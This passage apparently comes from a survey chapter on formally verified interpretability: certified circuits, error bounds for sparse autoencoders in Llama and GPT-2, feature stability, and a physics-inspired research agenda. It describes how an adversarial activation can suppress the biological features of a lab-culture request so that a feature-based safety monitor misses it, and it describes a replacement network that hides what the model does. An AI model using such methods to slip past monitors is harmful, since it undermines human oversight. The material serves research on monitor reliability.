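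Some certificates for circuits concern properties other than faithfulness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the search returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it. This protects against explanations that depend on a few odd examples, but it does not guarantee that the circuit agrees with the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies facts about attention in pretrained transformers, such as which parts of the input a component attends to most, and shows that they hold for all small changes to an input.

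### Replacement networks for language models

Researchers often replace one layer's calculation in a large language model with a network that is easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder turns the layer's activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activation from the list. A transcoder uses a similar list to predict the output of one step of the calculation from its input. People then read the labels of the active features as a description of what the model is doing. This description can be wrong whenever the replacement and the model differ.

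Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define how closely the two have to match. A sparse autoencoder is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a region $\mathcal H$ if

$$\|h-\text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every activation }h\in\mathcal H.$$

The left side is the largest error in any single entry of the activation. For a transcoder, the condition compares its output with that of the step it replaces. A region is the smallest box that contains the activations recorded at one layer for several rephrasings of a sentence.

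A verifier passes the whole box of inputs through both calculations at once and bounds the difference between their outputs. Tracking the two together can make the bound much tighter. Suppose the model outputs $x$, the replacement outputs $0.9x+0.1$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 2. The difference is $0.1x-0.1$, so it never exceeds 0.1 in size. A verifier that bounded each output separately would find only that one lies between 0 and 2 and the other between 0.1 and 1.9. It would then report a possible error of 1.9, which is a correct bound but too loose to be useful.

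Even good verifiers overestimate the error somewhat, so Ladner and Althoff also search for activations with a large error. The true worst case lies between the largest error they find and the bound they prove. For a sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of the language model Llama 3.2 1B, the largest error found was typically 0.055 and the proven bound 0.225 when the region of activations came from replacing a single word with a synonym. When the region came from complete rephrasings, they were 0.187 and 1.935.

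The gap was larger in later layers of every model they tested. The errors found by searching also grew, so the verifier's weakness isn't the only cause of the increase. They think the later layers are arguably too unfaithful to support meaningful interpretations.

They then retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, with a penalty on the size of the error region. This lowered the proved bound by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74.4 to 13.9, which makes the list of features easier to read.

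The original bound was so large that even the improved one is loose. In a comparison of training settings, the typical bound after retraining was still about 50, while the box of activations typically extends only about 0.7 in any direction from its centre. On one such box, a replacement that ignored its input and always output the centre would be $\delta$-equivalent with $\delta=0.7$. That replacement would fail on other sentences, but it shows that a bound of 50 can't establish that the autoencoder follows the changes in the model's activation from one paraphrase to the next. The autoencoder's true error may be well below 50.

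Retraining also worsened the typical bound for very small regions, from 11 to 30 at a radius of 0.01, but improved it from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1. The retrained autoencoder reconstructs ordinary activations slightly less well but resists disturbances better.

### Why stability isn't enough

A sentence's most active features may not stay the same when someone rephrases it. Ladner and Althoff took the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", in which one could replace "someone" with "somebody". They searched the region spanned by the activations of such variants for a point that suppresses the biological features of the word "culture", and found one where all four of these features had dropped out of the top eight. At that point, a safety monitor that relies on these features would not detect anything biological in the request.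 However, the search covered every point in the region, and this one may not correspond to any real sentence.

They also proved how many of the 20 strongest features for the original sentence must stay in the top 20 throughout the region. For each feature, the verifier computes its lowest possible value in the region. The feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach that value. Only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining.

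Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model's calculation changes, a faithful description has to change too. The box may also contribute, because the proof has to cover every combination of values in it, including those that no paraphrase produces.

A high survival rate wouldn't prove much on its own. Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case, a replacement network that shows the same harmless features whatever the model does. Its top features all survive every paraphrase, but they give a monitor no information about what the model is doing. Checking a bound on $\delta$ would reveal such a replacement if the activations vary enough.

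Stability and faithfulness together aren't enough. A circuit search that always returns the whole network has both, so papers on circuits also measure the circuit's size.

All of these bounds cover one layer at a time. To verify a complete model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every activation leaving one block of layers falls inside the region verified for the next block. Their regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

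Even a verified replacement could have too few features to represent something dangerous. Its feature labels, which usually come from a language model, would also remain unproved. Swapping the labels of two features would not change any bound on $\delta$.

### A research programme for worst-case guarantees

Compact proofs and layer-by-layer bounds face the same difficulty. A useful explanation leaves out details, and a proof has to bound the error that leaving them out could cause. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing a solution from physics.

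Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Renormalisation is a family of methods for moving from a fine description to a coarser one. Physicists average over the details below some scale, adjust the remaining quantities to compensate, and repeat. Some quantities become more important at each step, while others fade and can safely be ignored.

Greenspan and colleagues hope to sort the features of neural networks in the same way. Larger sparse autoencoders, for example, often split a general "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. With a theory of scale, an auditor might be able to determine when the general feature is enough and how much the finer ones could change the result. That would address the compounding errors in compact proofs by giving a reason to treat some noise as harmless.

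So far this is a research agenda whose stated aim is "guarantees—or at least diagnostics". It doesn't claim that neural networks strictly satisfy the conditions of the physical theory. Also, distance or energy is an obvious measure of scale in physics, but nobody knows which quantity should play that role in a network.

### Proofs that people can't read

A short proof or a tight bound doesn't show that anyone understands the program. Checking all 16.8 million inputs gives the tightest possible bound on a small transformer's accuracy but doesn't explain how the transformer works. Neither does a very short proof that its accuracy is at least zero. A proof that is both short and tight isn't enough either, since even the padded thermostat has a short proof that it matches the original exactly.

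People without specialist training may not understand a proof certificate that a machine can check. To address this, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a network to explain such certificates in plain language and tested it on 420 certificates about financial compliance. The explanations were completely sound in three of the 12 categories of certificate. In the other nine, a reader who relies on the explanation has a weaker guarantee than the certificate provides.
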